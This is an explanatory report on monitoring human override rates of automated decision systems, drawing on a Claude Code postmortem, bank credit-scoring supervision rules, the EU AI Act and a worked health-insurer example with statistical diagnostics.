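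The reversal on 7 April also shows why the type of account matters. The changelog entry for that day lists a return to high effort for business accounts and for users who connect through an API key or a cloud platform, but doesn't mention individual subscribers. According to the postmortem, all users had a default of high or above by 23 April. An analyst who marked 7 April as the end of the change for everyone might mix restored accounts with accounts still on medium effort.

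The brevity instruction was introduced on 16 April, the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so either could have caused a jump in interruptions that day. But the instruction also applied to people who stayed on Opus 4.6, so their interruptions would show the effect of the instruction without the new model.

Users who leave complicate all of these comparisons. If the people most affected by a fault stop using the product, the interruption rate can fall even though the fault remains. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

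### Staggered rollouts

A company that controls its own releases can give a change to a random group of users first and to the rest later, instead of relying on natural comparisons. Until the rest receive it, the two groups differ only by chance and by the change itself. On average, they have the same mix of new and experienced users and are equally affected by the day of the week and any other faults.

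Suppose a company wants to detect a rise in interruptions from 7% to 7.5% of turns. If turns are independent, each group needs about 48,000 turns for that difference to equal three standard errors. But turns by the same user resemble each other, so the sample size must be multiplied by the factor from the beta-binomial model, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of turns per user. With 50 turns per user and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is about 3.5, and each group needs about 167,000 turns from 3,300 users. A product with millions of turns could collect these within days, but a firm testing an agent on its own 200 programmers could not.

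Randomising users is safer than randomising sessions. A programmer who has just lost an afternoon to a faulty session will watch the next one more closely, whichever version it runs, and that would make the difference between versions harder to detect.

The company can test several changes at once if it assigns each one independently. For example, half the users get the lower effort setting, and a separate random draw decides who gets the new way of clearing old reasoning. The analyst estimates the effect of the lower effort setting by comparing everyone who has it with everyone who doesn't. Both groups contain about the same share of users with the other change, so its average effect cancels out. The analyst can also compare the four combinations to see whether the two changes together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

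Anthropic said after the postmortem that changes that might reduce the quality of the model's work would go through a gradual rollout, a waiting period and broader tests. The waiting period has to be long enough for a fault to appear. The bug that discarded reasoning could appear only after a user returned to a session left idle for more than an hour, so a trial of short sessions would have missed it.

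Even a randomized comparison of interruptions measures how users respond, which may not match the quality of the work. The brevity instruction gave users less text to read while the agent was working, so they may have had fewer chances to spot a mistake. The interruption rate could then have fallen while the code got worse. Running a fixed set of tasks through both versions avoids this problem, but only if the set includes the right tasks. Anthropic found no problem with the instruction on its first set and found the 3% drop only when it used a broader one.

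### Watching many streams at once

Splitting the data by three levels of experience, four releases, three models and five types of session produces 180 streams to chart. With limits at three standard errors, a stable stream gives a false alarm about once in 370 weeks. If all 180 are stable, together they give one about every two weeks, and the chance of at least one in any given week is 39%. A CUSUM for each stream would detect small changes sooner, but its false alarms would add up in the same way.

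The simplest remedy is to widen the limits. Setting each chart's limits at about 3.9 standard errors gives one false alarm a year across all 180 charts. Detecting a rise of the same size then takes about 1.7 times as many turns, which is a serious drawback for the smallest streams, such as new users of a day-old release.

Another method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Each week the analyst calculates a p-value for every stream, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the expected false share below 10%, the analyst finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.10 × k/180, and flags the k streams with the smallest p-values. A single unusual stream needs a p-value below about 0.0006, but if 20 streams have moved together, a p-value of 0.011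 is enough for each. This makes the method more sensitive when a fault is widespread. The 10% guarantee applies only to a single week's tests, and in a long run of quiet weeks every alarm will be false.

The pattern of alarms can be more informative than any single alarm. If the 180 streams were independent, five or more would cross three-standard-error limits in the same week by chance only about once in 6,600 weeks. They are not fully independent, because a holiday or server failure affects many of them at once. But if all five contain resumed sessions, across different models and levels of experience, the team should examine what the software does when a user returns after a break. If the five share only new users, the team should first check whether sign-ups have jumped.

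## Credit scoring and the EU AI Act: what rules ask organisations to monitor

Software companies decide for themselves which overrides to count. Banks that use credit scores have had official advice on this since at least 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued *Credit Scoring Models*. The OCC withdrew that bulletin in April 2026, and the EU's rules for credit-scoring AI don't apply until December 2027.

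### High-side and low-side overrides

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The lender sets a cutoff, and the system recommends approving applicants who score at or above it and rejecting the rest. Approving an applicant below the cutoff is called a low-side override, and rejecting one at or above it is called a high-side override.

*Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a chapter of the credit card manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, defines three override rates. The overall rate divides all overrides by all applicants. The high-side rate divides rejections above the cutoff by the number of applicants above it. The low-side rate divides approvals below the cutoff by the number of applicants below it.

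Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications a month, 700 above the cutoff and 300 below. Staff reject 35 of the 700 (5%) and approve 45 of the 300 (15%), so the overall override rate is 8%. An advertising campaign then attracts weaker applicants, and 500 applications now fall on each side of the cutoff. If staff behave as before, they reject 25 and approve 75, and the overall rate rises to 10%. The high-side and low-side rates stay at 5% and 15%, which is a good reason to chart them separately.

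Some banks have a cutoff band instead of a single cutoff. In the OCC's example, an analyst decides every application that scores between 190 and 210, and the bank leaves these out of its override figures. The OCC called this exclusion inappropriate and wanted banks to use the upper end of the band as the cutoff. If staff approve 10 of 200 applicants below the band and 90 of 150 within it, the low-side override rate is 5% without the band and 29% (100 of 350) by the OCC's method. An analyst who decides a case in the band has no recommendation to override, but the OCC wanted to include these cases because they help to show how well the score works for marginal applicants.

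### Reason codes and maximum rates

The OCC and the FDIC both sort overrides by reason:

- An informational override uses facts that the score leaves out, such as a large deposit the applicant keeps at the bank.
- A policy override follows a special rule that managers have set for certain applications.
- An intuitive override rests on what the OCC calls "gut feeling".

The OCC wanted a report that tracked all overrides by reason. If policy overrides jump in the month a new rule takes effect, the rule is the likely cause. A steady rise in informational overrides suggests that the score lacks something that predicts repayment. The reason codes can be unreliable, because a loan officer who acts on instinct can usually find a fact to cite.

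The OCC also recommended that banks keep a chronology log, a dated record of events that affect lending, and noted that many didn't. Anthropic had to reconstruct a similar record for Claude Code after users complained.

The OCC told banks to set their own maximum override rates and noted that the manual for a purchased scoring model prescribes a reasonable level. It gave no number because the right level depends on the product and on how much the bank relies on the score. A reader of BankersOnline, a trade site, had heard that examiners look for discrimination when a lender overrides more than 10% of scores. The site replied that the "word on the street" supported this, at least for the OCC, but that the written procedures contained no such rule. The 10% figure is therefore hearsay, though it is a convenient example of a fixed tolerance.

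The FDIC manual's chapter on *Scoring and Modeling* warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cutoff, though it accepts a temporary rise while staff learn to trust a new system. The FDIC also treats very few exceptions, meaning approved loans that break the bank's lending policy, as a warning sign. If a bank records none, its policy may be too vague to break. These exceptions include low-side overrides but not high-side ones.

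### A fixed tolerance compared with a chart

Suppose a bank checks each branch monthly against a tolerance of 10%. The next table gives the chance that a branch's recorded rate exceeds 10% for different true rates, if decisions are independent.

| True override rate | Branch with 100 decisions a month | Branch with 2,000 decisions a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | practically zero |
| 8% | 18% | 0.06% |
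| 9% | 29% | 6% |
| 12% | 67% | 99.7% |

A small branch with a true rate of 8% is within the tolerance, but it has an 18% chance of breaching the limit in any month, which amounts to about two chance breaches a year. If the bank has 50 such branches, about nine will be in breach in any month, and most of the branches in breach the next month will be different. If a rate of exactly 10% also counts as a breach, each small branch's monthly chance rises from 18% to 28%.

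The large branch has the opposite problem. If its true rate climbs steadily from 5% to 9% over two years, there is only about an 11% chance that at least one month breaches the tolerance. A p-chart with a 5% baseline has limits of about 3.5% and 6.5%, and would signal after seven months on average. A chart with limits widened for overdispersion would take longer.

A p-chart would give the small branch few false alarms, but it would be slow to detect a real rise. With a baseline of 8%, the chart's upper limit is about 16%, and a stable branch's rate would cross it once in 35 years. After a rise to 12%, the chart would take almost a year on average to signal. The OCC accepted that smaller banks might need 6 to 12 months, or longer, to collect enough loans for a valid analysis. If the small branch compares its rate with the tolerance once a year, using all 1,200 decisions, the chance of a false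 breach falls to 0.6%.

A fixed tolerance is still useful because a bank can't use a chart to judge whether a branch's usual override rate is acceptable. A branch that has always overridden 14% of scores would look stable on its own chart. The bank can keep the tolerance and allow for chance by flagging a branch only when its number of overrides would be surprisingly high for a true rate of 10%. If the bank accepts a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a branch exactly at that limit, the threshold is 16 overrides out of 100 or 223 out of 2,000. The small branch with a true rate of 8% would then be flagged in 0.6% of months instead of 18%.

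### US model-risk guidance before and after April 2026

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it with technical changes in 2017, as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance made analysing overrides part of ongoing monitoring for almost any model. The agencies treated overrides as a sign that the model had limitations or was in some respect not working as intended, and asked banks to evaluate the reasons for them and track the results. In their view, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, often meant that the model needed revision or redevelopment.

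Overrides that improve results are stronger evidence than a high override rate, which may only mean that reviewers reject many correct outputs. Better results show that reviewers have information the model lacks. But a lender can check for improvement directly only in low-side overrides, where reviewers approve applicants who scored below the cutoff, because rejected applicants never get a loan to repay.

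If the score predicts that 12% of the bank's 45 low-side approvals a month will default, and only 6% do, six months of these loans would produce about 16 defaults instead of 32, a gap of three standard errors. However, the OCC said a borrower's creditworthiness can take up to 18 to 24 months to become clear, so the bank might wait two years or more for this evidence.

The 2011 passage on overrides is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued new joint guidance. The Federal Reserve's letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaces SR 11-7, and the OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), rescinds both its copy of the 2011 guidance and the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The FDIC announced its own withdrawal of the 2011 guidance in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The OCC's list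 of rescissions doesn't cover the FDIC's credit card manual, a separate document.

The new text, which the Federal Reserve publishes as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, doesn't mention overrides. It still recommends monitoring whether a model performs as expected, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and listening to its users. A bank could use an override rate to help monitor performance. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

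The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that drafts lending decisions. According to the OCC, the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

Fair-lending law gives US banks a separate reason to keep records of overrides. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, sex and certain other characteristics. Overrides can lead to such treatment when two applicants have the same score. In 1997 the OCC described how its examiners might compare applicants approved through an override with similarly scored applicants from a protected group who were rejected. That comparison requires a record of each override and the reason for it, not just a monthly override rate.

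### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The Act places some duties on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

Article 14, on human oversight, mainly requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard or override that output. The article doesn't require anyone to count overrides, and it sets no minimum or maximum rate.

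Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Banks and other financial institutions are treated as fulfilling the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal-governance rules in EU financial law.

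Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Six months of logs would give only 26 weekly data points for a baseline, and a lender could have deleted them long before it learned which loans had defaulted. A lender that wants to study its overrides should therefore keep the logs for longer than the minimum.

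Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. Each provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers, to check that the system still complies with the Act. Override rates fit most naturally into this monitoring, because a provider that receives them from many banks could detect a fault too small for any one bank to notice.

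None of the three articles mentions an override rate, a control chart or any other statistical method. A provider could partly fill this gap in the instructions for use, which must describe the human oversight measures. If the provider used them to tell each bank to chart its high-side and low-side override rates, the bank would be expected to do so as part of monitoring the system.

These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, which include credit scoring. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028.

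### NIST's suggestion

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to recommending that organisations track an override rate. An appendix to *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, suggests that organisations may find it useful to collect and analyse data on how often and why people overrule an AI system. The framework also calls for monitoring plans that include ways to appeal and override decisions, but it gives no threshold or method for deciding when the override rate has changed. NIST's *Manage*, a page of the accompanying playbook, carries a notice that the framework is under revision.

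### When staff know the rate is watched

A maximum override rate gives staff a reason to keep the recorded rate down, even when their overrides are right. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

The simplest response is to override less. In the Polish job centres described earlier, some managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny. This is good evidence that the problem occurs, but it doesn't show how far the rate fell or how many wrong decisions went uncorrected as a result.

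Staff can also lower the rate without changing any lending decisions. Suppose the bank whose staff approve 45 of 300 applicants below the cutoff sets a maximum low-side rate of 10%. A loan officer could enter a higher income for an applicant, which lifts the score above the cutoff. If officers do this for 17 of the 45, the log shows 28 overrides among 283 applicants below the cutoff, a rate of 9.9%, though the same 45 people still get loans. Managers can also reduce the rate by lowering the cutoff, which turns some overrides into ordinary approvals.

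Reason codes can also become unreliable if staff remove or change them. The FDIC notes that banks often keep an exception code on a loan after the condition that triggered it has ended, to compare how such loans perform. It tells examiners to check whether dropping or changing codes has made the tracking unreliable. If staff remove the code once a borrower has paid on time for a year, the loans that still carry it will show worse performance than exception loans as a whole.

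A bank already stores each score and final decision, so software can identify every override by comparing them, without relying on staff to report it. This doesn't help with altered inputs, but the bank can also store the first version of each application and count the edits that move a score across the cutoff. The OCC's bulletin recommended comparing the actual distribution of scores with the expected one, which could reveal a suspicious cluster just above the cutoff.

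A bank can also treat very low override rates as a warning, as the FDIC does with exceptions. Staff would then find it harder to satisfy the bank by never overriding, but they could add a few harmless overrides to stay in the accepted range. Checking a sample of decisions where staff agreed with the score is harder to evade, because it measures whether they let errors through.

A bank could also promise not to use the rate to judge individual employees. This conflicts with one of the reasons the FDIC gives for tracking exceptions, which is to hold staff accountable for following policy. A bank could try to do both by investigating individual overrides for misconduct and using the overall rate only to look for changes in the system, though staff may not trust it to keep the two separate.

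Even without a target, staff incentives can affect the override rate. The 2011 guidance pointed out that people are less likely to challenge a model's output when it benefits them. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each new loan has a reason to override rejections but not approvals. If the bank raises the bonus, the low-side rate may rise and the high-side rate may fall, even though the score works as well as before.

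The OCC and FDIC documents give no figures on how often staff manipulate override rates. A bank could measure the effect of its own override tolerance by introducing it first in a random half of its branches. If the override rate falls there and the share of bad decisions stays the same among decisions where staff followed the score, staff have probably cut unnecessary overrides. If that share rises, the tolerance has discouraged overrides the bank needed.

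## Tracing an alarm to its cause: a worked example

An alarm from a control chart, or a breach of a bank's tolerance, starts an investigation but doesn't show the cause. Some checks take an hour and others take weeks of expert time, so the order in which they are done matters.

The health insurer in this example and all its figures are invented. Its software recommends paying or refusing each claim, and a reviewer can override the recommendation. The software handles about 10,000 claims a month. Reviewers overrode 8.0% of recommendations from November to April and 10.1% in May, well above the 8.8% upper limit on the insurer's p-chart. Three changes at the start of May could each have raised the rate. A new hospital group joined the insurer's network, the developers released a new document reader (the component that turns scanned invoices into text), and four new reviewers started work.

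### Check the record first

Logging errors can raise the recorded override rate from 8% to 10.1% without any change in the software, the claims or the reviewers. In an ordinary month, reviewers override 800 of 10,000 claims. If a logging failure loses 2,079 of the accepted claims, the log contains 800 overrides among 7,921 claims, which is 10.1%. Counting 234 overrides twice also gives 10.1%, because the log then contains 1,034 overrides among 10,234 claims.

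The insurer can find most such errors in a day. Staff search the log for repeated claim numbers and compare its total with the number of claims the payments department settled. They also look up 100 claims from the payments system in the log, because a sample from the log itself could never reveal missing entries. Then they check that the log still counts the same actions as overrides. If an update lets reviewers correct a misspelled name on the form they use to change a recommendation, the log may count each correction as an override. A new default button can change how often people override, even if the log is accurate.

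*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, the Mayo Clinic study, defined a turning point as at least a doubling or halving in how often an alert fired. When an alert fires twice as often, the number of overrides can double while the override rate stays the same, so it also matters which number changed.

The last part of this check is a timeline of releases, rule changes, new staff and new customers, like the chronology log the OCC recommended to banks. The insurer finds no error in its record and no rule change. But its timeline has three events in one week, so dates alone can't identify the cause.

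### Separate case mix from behaviour

The insurer classes claims as routine or complex.

| Kind of claim | Average month before May | Overrides | May | Overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 7,000 | 350 (5%) |
| Complex | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 3,000 | 660 (22%) |
| All | 10,000 | 800 (8.0%) | 10,000 | 1,010 (10.1%) |

Complex claims have become more common, and reviewers also override them slightly more often. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to measure the two effects separately. It requires only the shares and the rates, as Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out, so the insurer can use monthly totals without opening anyone's medical records. The formulas are:

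mix part = sum of (change in share × average of old and new rates)

rate part = sum of (change in rate × average of old and new shares)

For the insurer, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The share of routine claims falls by 0.10, and their average override rate is 5%. This contributes −0.10 × 5, or −0.5 percentage points.
2. The share of complex claims rises by 0.10, and the average of 20% and 22% is 21%. This contributes 0.10 × 21, or +2.1 points.
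3. The mix part is therefore −0.5 + 2.1, or 1.6 points.
4. The override rate for routine claims hasn't changed, so it contributes nothing to the rate part.
5. The rate for complex claims rises by 2 points, and their average share is 0.25. The rate part is 2 × 0.25, or 0.5 points.

The two parts add up to the full rise of 2.1 points. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* uses the same formula and explains the mix part as the difference there would be if the proportions of each group had changed but the rates within the groups had not.

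The averages matter because the two changes overlap. The new mix would have added 1.5 points at the old override rates, and the new rates would have added 0.4 points at the old mix. The other 0.2 points arise because reviewers now override a larger share of a kind of claim that has also become more common. Kitagawa's two-part formula divides this interaction equally between the two changes, while her three-part version reports it separately. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses a three-part split for its main results and the two-part split as an alternative.

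An analyst who assumes that one change came first counts the whole interaction as part of the other change. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) warns that the results can differ a lot depending on the order assumed. For the insurer, the order hardly matters, since the mix part is 1.5 points one way and 1.7 the other. If the override rate for complex claims had doubled to 40%, the mix part would be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5 points, and the analyst would do better to report the interaction separately. For more than two factors, the US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives formulas that divide the change among all of them without an interaction term.

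The rate part is only what remains after accounting for the mix. *Bladder cancer in Africa, 2010–2023*, which applies a related method to cancer counts, does not treat its rate part as a causal effect because it could reflect changes in detection or registration as well as in the disease. The insurer's 0.5 points could also be chance. The overall rise is about 6.5 standard errors, but the rise among complex claims is only 2.4, so the mix accounted for most of the alarm's strength.

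A change in the mix of complex claims could also explain the remainder. Suppose half of them used to be surgical claims, which reviewers override 30% of the time, and the other half were claims they override 10% of the time. If surgical claims grew to 60% of complex claims, the override rate for the whole group would rise from 20% to 22%. The insurer checks the types of complex claim and finds their proportions unchanged.

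### When the system changes the mix

The mix part may not be harmless, because the software may have caused it. In the insurer's table, the total is the same and 1,000 claims seem to have moved from routine to complex, as they would if the sorting rule had changed. To check, the insurer can apply April's sorting rule to May's claims. If the share of routine claims were 80%, the software would have only changed the labels. The share is 70%, and the additional complex claims come from the new hospital group.

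Relabelling can also make the calculation misleading when nothing important has happened. Suppose 1,000 ordinary routine claims are relabelled "complex" and reviewers treat them as before. The overall rate stays at 8.0%, but Kitagawa's method gives a mix part of +1.25 points and a rate part of −1.25 points.

The same shares can have different causes, so it helps to check the counts too. If the insurer began paying 3,333 of the simplest claims automatically, the queue would shrink to 4,667 routine and 2,000 complex claims. The shares would be 70% and 30%, as in May, but the cause would be a policy change rather than a new customer.

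A model fault can also change the mix indirectly. If the software wrongly refuses some claims, patients may resubmit them with letters and extra invoices, and the insurer will class these as complex. Kitagawa's method would then attribute the effect to mix, even though the fault caused it. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at Amazon in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*. They built a system there that splits up changes in more than 130 business metrics in a similar way. It takes about a second to run, but in simulations it failed when one cause influenced another, as when price affects the number of units sold.

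The alternative they tested requires the analyst to draw a graph of which variables affect which. In simulations, it found the right causes only when the graph was correct, and it was unreliable with only 30 observations. For one Amazon vendor, the two methods swapped the contributions of page views and of the share of visitors who buy. Zhou and colleagues propose adding causal information to the simple split. The insurer has one month of data since the change, so it does better to count how many of May's complex claims are resubmissions, and it finds no increase.

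### Three explanations for the remaining half-point

The insurer still has to explain why reviewers now override 22% of complex claims instead of 20%. The formula from the start was r = e·s + (1 − e)·f. For complex claims, an audit last year put the error rate e at 20% and found that reviewers overrode 60% of wrong recommendations (s) and 10% of correct ones (f). A change in any one of these could account for the rise:

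| Situation | e | s | f | Override rate | Wrong recommendations that get past the reviewer, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before May | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% | 80 |
| Software makes more errors | 24% | 60% | 10% | 22% | 96 |
| Reviewers catch more errors | 20% | 70% | 10% | 22% | 60 |
| Reviewers warier of correct recommendations | 20% | 60% | 12.5% | 22% | 80 |

One of these changes is a fault, another is an improvement, and the third wastes reviewers' time.

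### Compare reviewers, sites and versions

The easiest next step is to divide the complex claims by reviewer, location and software version, because the log already records all three. This comparison shows which groups the change occurred in, but it doesn't estimate e, s or f.

The four new reviewers handled 600 of the 3,000 complex claims in May. To cause the whole rise by themselves, they would have had to override 30% of them. They overrode 22.5%, and their experienced colleagues overrode 21.9%, so the new staff don't explain the rise. The rates at the insurer's two offices were also similar.

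The new document reader processes only scanned invoices. Reviewers overrode 25% of the 1,200 complex claims with scanned invoices and 20% of the 1,800 with electronic ones. Before May, both rates were 20%. The 5-point gap is about 3.2 standard errors, which suggests a problem with the reader.

This kind of comparison fails when the groups receive different cases. It also produces false leads if analysts split the data in enough ways. The insurer had a reason to look at scanned invoices before it saw the result, which makes the finding more credible. A staggered rollout of the reader, as described for Claude Code, would have given stronger evidence.

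### Replay stored cases through the system

A replay test runs a fixed set of stored cases through the current system. The test estimates e for those cases if experts have already settled the correct answers. Without those answers, it shows only whether the outputs have changed.

The insurer has 500 complex claims from last year with scanned invoices and settled answers. Its analysts first feed the stored text of each invoice into the current software, and every recommendation is the same as before. But that text came from the old document reader. When the analysts start from the original scans, 62 recommendations that used to be right are now wrong, and 12 that used to be wrong are now right. Errors rise from 100 to 150, so e rises from 20% to 30%. With s and f unchanged, the formula gives an override rate of 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 10%, or 25%, the rate observed for scanned claims in May. The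 new reader turns out to skip the last lines of invoices longer than one page, which doesn't affect routine claims because their invoices are only one page long.

Using the same claims twice makes the test more sensitive. Only the 74 changed recommendations matter, and among them new errors outnumber corrected ones by 50, which is 5.8 standard errors. Two separate samples of 500 claims with error rates of 20% and 30% would differ by only 3.7 standard errors.

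Computing costs almost nothing, and most of the expense is storing original documents and paying experts to settle the answers. The test can fail, as it did in the insurer's first attempt. A replay of finished records would also have missed Allegheny's fault, which arose only during live calls. Analysts have to compare the recalculated scores with the scores staff saw.

For a language model, the replay must include the exact instructions as well as the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial AI scribes in which changing only the AI judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They also note that fixed cases can't show whether a system is reliable on the current case mix. This limit applies here because the insurer's stored claims include none from the new hospital group.

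A replay set that is too small can lead to the wrong diagnosis. In Li's continuous replay test, an AI judge kept re-grading a fixed replay set of human-labelled items while also grading a product's new outputs. If the judge's grades on the fixed items shifted before the product's grades appeared to fall, or soon enough afterwards, the monitor attributed the fall to the judge. Li then made the judge harsher. With 200 fixed items and one re-graded for every five new outputs, the monitor correctly attributed the fall to the judge in all 60 runs, but with 50 items and one re-graded for every 20 outputs, it attributed the fall to the product in 48 of the 60.

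Waiting longer before reaching a verdict also reduced errors. In another experiment, Li gave the judge a stricter instruction. The monitor wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of 120 runs when it waited for 50 more outputs after the first alarm, and in 10 when it waited for 300.

### Seed the queue with known cases

The replay explains the rise, but reviewers' behavior could have changed as well. If e is now 24% across all complex claims, an s of 50% and an f of 13% would also give an override rate of 22%. Seeded cases, which have known answers and look like ordinary work, can rule this out. The share of seeded wrong recommendations that reviewers override estimates s, and the share of seeded correct ones they override estimates f.

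Airports have used this method on a large scale. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into the images of passengers' bags, and the software records how often screeners notice them (the hit rate). Screeners judge the X-rays themselves, with no recommendation to override, but the hit rate measures the same kind of ability as s. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

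In the same study, 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 of the images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images with the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% for images with the threat in a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. If screeners caught all the flawed or unrealistic images, their hit rate on the others would be about 82%. The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those with higher rates also do better on a certification test.

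Seeding can also change what it measures. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and one purpose of the airport programme is to make them less rare. If the insurer adds 220 wrong recommendations to a month's complex claims, the share of recommendations that are wrong rises from 24% to 29%, which may make reviewers more alert.

The insurer needs roughly 220 wrong cases to distinguish an s of 60% from one of 70% by three standard errors. Reviewers need 55 hours to check them, at 15 minutes each. Distinguishing an f of 10% from one of 12.5% would take about 1,300 correct cases, but the insurer can calculate f from the other quantities instead. Reviewers override 134 of the 220 seeded cases, so s is 61%. With r at 22% and e at 24%, f is (0.22 − 0.24 × 0.61)/0.76, or just under 10%. Reviewers are behaving much as they did last year.

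The insurer has to stop seeded claims from causing real payments or refusals. It also has to remove them from its statistics, because they would make the override rate for complex claims appear to be 24.7% instead of 22%.

### Review a random sample blind

Last year's figures for e, s and f came from a blind second review. The insurer drew 1,000 finished complex claims at random, including those where the first reviewer had accepted the recommendation. An experienced reviewer then decided each claim without seeing the recommendation or the first decision:

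| Second reviewer's verdict on the recommendation | First reviewer overrode it | First reviewer accepted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong (200) | 120 | 80 |
| Correct (800) | 80 | 720 |

The table gives all three terms. The share of wrong recommendations, e, is 200/1,000. The first reviewer overrode 120 of the 200 wrong recommendations, so s is 120/200, and 80 of the 800 correct ones, so f is 80/800. An audit of the 200 overrides alone would have missed the 80 wrong recommendations that the reviewer didn't override.

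This method uses real, current cases, so it can detect errors that don't appear in a replay set or a seeded queue. But it is slow and expensive, since reviewing 1,000 claims at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours. An AI model would be a cheaper second reviewer, but it might not be safe. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which AI judges, asked to give a simple pass or fail, passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

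Human second reviewers also make mistakes. If the insurer's second reviewer had been wrong on a random 10% of claims, the audit would have put e at 26%, s at 45% and f at 11%, instead of the true 20%, 60% and 10%. The first reviewers would have looked much worse at catching errors than they are. Repeating the audit with the same second reviewer would still show most of a change. For example, a rise in e from 20% to 24% would appear as a rise from 26% to 29%.

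Some disagreements aren't mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend identifying which questions have one right answer and having experts resolve their differences on those. They recommend keeping the disagreement in the record when experts can reasonably differ.

### Published methods for attributing a shift

Researchers have developed more general ways to explain why a model's performance changed. The mix part corresponds to what they call covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and the rate part corresponds to concept shift, a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. Most of this work concerns model errors, but an analyst could study overrides in the same way.

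*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) deals with credit scores that have become worse at separating borrowers who repay from those who default. It first tests whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the decline, then tests for covariate shift, and attributes any unexplained decline to the model. The order is sensible, but attributing what is unexplained to the model is riskier for override rates, because the reviewers could also be the cause.

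*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first splits the change into two parts, which for the insurer would attribute 1.5 points to the inputs and 0.6 to the outcomes. It then searches for subgroups where performance has fallen sharply, and for the variables responsible. Before the search, an expert has to set the minimum subgroup size and the smallest change worth finding. Complex claims with scanned invoices are 12% of the insurer's queue, so a minimum size of 15% would have excluded them.

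*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) tries to explain a concept shift by finding the smallest set of input features needed to correct the old model and recover its lost performance. In tests on partly simulated data, where the researchers knew which features had shifted, the method identified them much better than its competitors did. For the insurer, it might pick out the invoice format. But in override data, a concept shift can come from e, s or f, so the insurer would still need a replay test or seeded cases to find out which.

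*TRACE* (2026) is more useful before a release. It compares an old and a new model on the original data and uses four terms to set an upper bound on the change in performance. One term measures how much the model changed, another measures how much the inputs shifted, and the other two measure how well each model generalises from its training data. The terms only bound the observed change, so they needn't add up to it as Kitagawa's two parts do.

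### Repair the fault and assign the work

After the insurer's developers restore the old document reader, the overall override rate should fall from 10.1% to 9.5%. It should stay above 8.0% because 30% of claims are still complex, so a manager who expected 8.0% would wrongly think the repair had failed. That drop is too small to confirm in a month, so the insurer should watch complex claims with scanned invoices, where the rate should return from 25% to 20%.

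The change in the mix of claims also needs attention. The fault let about 48 more wrong recommendations a month past reviewers. At last year's error rates, the 1,000 additional complex claims added about 80, minus the few that would have come from the routine claims they replaced. The insurer may need more experienced reviewers or more time per claim, even though neither the software nor the staff caused this part of the rise.

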